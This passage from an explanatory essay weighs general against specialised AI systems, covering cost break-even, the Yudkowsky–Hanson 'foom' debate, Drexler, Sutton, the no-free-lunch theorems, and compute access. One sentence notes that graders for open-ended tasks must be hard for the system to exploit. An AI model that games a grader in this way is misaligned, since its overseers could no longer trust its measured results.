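A general model is the better choice when a task is new, comes up rarely and allows time to think. GPT-6 Astra did not need a new simulator, reward function or training run for each ARC-AGI-3 game. A specialised system would have needed at least some of these, and might not have had enough attempts to learn from.

General models are too slow for some tasks. The Delft racing drone has only two milliseconds for each decision, which is enough for its small network but not for a large language model that reasons at length before acting. The large model could still help write the simulator or choose the small network's rewards.

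Price depends on how often the system will run. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817 for one pass through the test games, about 14 times the price of the final training run for the Generals.io agent. The agent can play only one game, but each further match costs very little. A specialist pays for itself after this number of uses:

uses needed = cost of building the specialist / (general model's cost per use − specialist's cost per use)

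If a specialist costs $30,000 to build and one cent per game to run, and a general model costs $10 per game, the specialist becomes cheaper after about 3,000 games. For 50 games, the general model would cost $500.

A specialised system is also the better choice for peak strength when a fast simulator and an exact score are available, because it can practise one task through millions of games of self-play, as Ataraxos did in Stratego. A general model that plays well might be good enough as a practice partner, but it would not replace the specialised system for someone who needs the strongest possible opponent.

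## The dispute over what reuse says about the cost of AI

AlphaGo Zero also became evidence in an older argument about AI. Since 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating whether one AI system could rapidly become far more capable than everything around it, a scenario they called "foom". They disagreed partly about whether each new domain would need its own expensive expertise.

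### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), argued roughly as follows:

1. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than the versions that had learned from human games.
2. Hanson expected this kind of accumulated knowledge to stop AI from improving quickly in many domains at once. It was no obstacle in Go, so other domains may also need less specialised content than they seem to.
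3. A builder who needs few specialised components doesn't need a whole market of suppliers. One laboratory can therefore pull far ahead.
4. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. They did this without redesigning themselves, so fast gains don't depend on self-improvement.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it. His argument is weakest on self-play, because few other domains offer the unlimited practice and exact scoring that Go does.

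### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression often predicts better than people, though it needs little more than matrix inversion. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and its builders struggle more with the complexity than with finding the right tools. A general AI would need to be competent at almost as many tasks as a national economy, and one innovation changes a nation much less than it changes one firm's product.

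Hanson's position is therefore consistent with a cheap superhuman Go program. He predicts high costs only for broad systems, because someone has to build many parts and make them work together.

Some readers thought this gave AlphaGo Zero too little credit. Its developers had added a tool but also removed several parts of the original AlphaGo. If later tools also replaced complicated combinations of parts, systems could become simpler as they became more capable.

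In 2016, after the original AlphaGo's success, a commenter replying to Hanson wrote that believers in foom seemed to be extrapolating a trend in which each new superhuman system takes less human work than the last. Eventually the work would fall to zero, and only computing would limit how fast new systems appear. The commenter doubted that even this would produce a general AI, since the result would be a collection of specialised systems.

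The first part of that trend looks real. Author lists shrank from 34 names for DeepNash to three for the Generals.io paper, and a coding agent can now build a strong Connect Four player in a few hours. But the trend reaches zero only if agents can do every part of the work. If a project takes eight months of programming and two months of testing, it would still take two months even if agents did all the programming instantly.

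### The evidence since 2017

Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson could fall back on the assumption that the real world contains many hard-to-learn facts that people gathered over centuries and an AI could not absorb quickly. Yudkowsky asked people to watch for signs that this was false. Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the most broadly capable systems. He had earlier asked for a dataset of software projects showing that innovations in AI were unusually large and general. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said that long-run data showing AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be persuasive.

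Language models are strong evidence against the assumption about absorbing knowledge. A general network design can learn much of what people have written down, and by September 2026 a general model could solve nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. However, the models learned from human writing, so the content Hanson considered important did matter. Facts that nobody has written down still take a lot of work to collect. For example, the Delft team had to fly and throw its drone to find out how that particular machine behaved.

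The evidence on complexity is also mixed. One network can now translate, write code and play games, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectations than to Hanson's. But a model's ARC-AGI-3 score can depend heavily on the software around it, and laboratories buy training environments from dozens of specialised companies, which looks a lot like the market of suppliers Hanson had in mind.

Hanson has the better case on whether one laboratory would pull ahead, at least in games. In 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero, KataGo reached superhuman strength with about $25,000 of computing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013, judges that Hanson did slightly better overall. Most developers converged on similar networks, and an improvement to one now tends to help the others. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay within one project because AI designs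 were so different. He had also expected algorithms to matter much more than computing.

Some readers who replied to the review disagreed with parts of this verdict. One thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because developers mostly retrain systems without reusing anything. That describes AlphaZero fairly well but not computer vision, where developers routinely reuse trained networks. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was clearly right about very general designs, and Hanson about the importance of computing and large investments.

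JumpStart found that borrowed settings gave about half the benefit of full tuning. That result is more informative about the cost of specialised systems than either man's predictions.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a future in which cheap development produces many specialised systems instead of one dominant agent. In his account, automated research improves general building blocks such as algorithms, network designs and training methods. A development service then uses those blocks to build a system for a particular task, such as translation or engineering design, and the improved systems help with further research.

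The finished system doesn't need the ability to develop AI. A translation program can run cheaply because its developer has already paid for the learning and can spread that cost over every copy. Developers can also pool experience. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can supply data for one training process.

Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from competence. Even an ideal learning algorithm would only make competence possible, because learning still takes time, information and resources. The teams that reused PPO for robots, for example, still had to do most of the other work.

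Drexler expected specialised systems to provide most services, but later acknowledged that language models had surprised him by providing many different services with one technology. Developers still specialise these models through fine-tuning and prompts, so general models have often become another component of specialised systems.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a domain into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a general method that can use more computing eventually does better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

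The Generals.io project partly fits this pattern, because Straka's second agent overtook the first without the human games or shaped rewards that the first had used. KataGo's Go-specific techniques fit the part of the pattern about short-term help.

Sutton's essay is about which methods work best in the long run, and the best method can still be expensive. A builder who replaces expert knowledge with computing saves money only if the extra computing costs less than the experts. Sutton attributed the long-run success of general methods to the falling price of computation. If he is right, much of the saving comes from better chips, and reusable algorithms let builders take advantage of them.

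### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to contradict all of this. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorem as proof that every domain needs its own algorithm. Igel and Toussaint give an exact version for search in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

Let X be a finite set of possible solutions and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score in Y to each solution in X. An algorithm tries solutions one at a time without repeating any, and may use the scores it has already seen to choose the next. Let s(f, m, a) be the list of scores that algorithm a has seen after m tries on problem f, and let c be any measure of performance calculated from that list. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number of tries m and any value k:

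number of problems with c(s(f, m, a)) = k equals number of problems with c(s(f, m, b)) = k

The count covers every possible function from X to Y. If all of them are equally likely, every algorithm, including random guessing, performs equally well on average.

A sharper version of the theorem covers smaller sets of problems. All algorithms perform equally over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among its solutions always produces a problem in the set.

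Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. Shuffling the contents always gives one of the same four problems, so the set of problems is closed under shuffling. An algorithm needs 1, 2, 3 or 4 tries to find the prize, with an average of 2.5, whatever order it opens the boxes in. Now suppose the prize is only ever in box 1 or box 2, with equal probability. The set is no longer closed, because a shuffle could move the prize to box 4. An algorithm that starts with boxes 1 and 2 needs 1.5 tries on average, and one that leaves them until last needs 3.5.

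Practical problems usually resemble the second case. A slightly different motor command tends to move a robot slightly differently, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern. Igel and Toussaint show that a set of problems can't be closed if neighbouring solutions never differ by the full range of scores. Closed sets are also rare. With four solutions and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of problems are closed.

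This removes the theorem's objection to general algorithms, but it doesn't tell a builder which algorithm to use. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, stresses this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it will face. Pointing out that real problems have structure doesn't establish that match. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives this concern less weight, observing that many people get good results from general algorithms without being able to say what structure their problems have.

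In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why neural networks work on so many tasks. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly all randomly chosen datasets have high complexity, but real problems tend to produce data with low complexity. In their experiments, language models were also more likely to generate simple sequences, even when their weights were random. This shared tendency towards simplicity could allow one kind of learner to work on many tasks that look unrelated.

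It can't guarantee success on the next task, though, as DreamerV3's failure with the simulated dog showed.

### Cheap training and slow deployment

A trained system can be cheap to build and still take years to become useful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will limit the pace. Two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

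Part of their argument is that AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify is pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so these results are evidence about AI in 2026, not of a permanent limit.

The distinction also helps explain where algorithm transfer has been cheapest. Go, Stratego and sorting code all have scores that a computer can calculate, and the same score trains the system and shows whether it works. An open-ended task needs human judges or a grader that the system cannot easily exploit, and both are expensive. Builders can sometimes make a task verifiable, as AlphaProof's developers did with Lean, but doing so is a research project in itself.

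The rest of the argument is about institutions. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues think too many people end their analysis there. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. They also suggest that caution may have gone too far with self-driving cars, which face resistance even though, in their view, they are safer than human drivers.

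These delays matter a great deal in medicine and much less for a game-playing program, which its developer can put online the day it is finished. After a tumour-finding network has passed its tests, someone still has to get it approved and fit it into doctors' work, and reusing an algorithm does little to make that cheaper.

### Small teams and owners of computing

Lower costs could help small teams catch up or help the largest companies get further ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which reduces the cost of reaching a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which raises the level that can be reached on a given budget.

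Their main example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop. They report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for this accuracy every nine months. Over four years, those rates would cut the cost by a factor of 4 through hardware and about 40 through algorithms, or about 160 together. The rates come from longer periods, so the split is approximate, but new algorithms seem to have contributed far more than better chips.

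Both effects can occur without changing the performance gap between rich and poor developers. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds one point of performance. A laboratory with $10 million is then three points ahead of a team with $10,000. If training becomes ten times more efficient, each gains a point. The team can now do what used to cost $100,000, but it is still three points behind.

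The gap closes if extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Beating the best human at a board game is also a fixed target, and small teams reached it in Stratego and Generals.io for a few thousand dollars or less. Extra performance stays useful when programs compete with each other, because a small advantage can decide who wins.

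For general language models, researchers disagree about whether small developers will catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will, because each further increase in computing improves a model less. In their analysis, even a company whose computing grows exponentially faster than everyone else's eventually has little advantage. The analysis assumes that developers keep training on next-word prediction with a fixed distribution of text, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends it to the computing used while a model is answering. The paper finds diminishing returns there as well, at least on a single task, but a company with more computing could also do more tasks.

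Other evidence favours large developers. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements in training language models work much better at large scale. Developers at the frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how this changes the usual formula for capability C:

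C = A × T

In this formula, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Doubling A doubles capability for everyone. In an extreme alternative, a better algorithm helps only developers whose T is greater than A. A small team could then download the newest method for free and gain nothing from it.

These findings are about training language models from scratch. They suggest that free algorithms won't be enough to compete with the largest laboratories on general ability. A small team may still be able to build a good specialised system, especially if it starts with a pretrained model that someone else has released.

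Low costs also limit what the builder of a specialised system can charge. The commenter who wrote about labour trends imagined a version of AlphaGo that designed houses. Nobody would pay more for it than the cost of building their own, so if the method was public and training was cheap, the price would be low and customers would get most of the benefit. A builder could charge more only by owning something that rivals couldn't cheaply copy, such as private data, a hard-to-build simulator or a record of successful tests.
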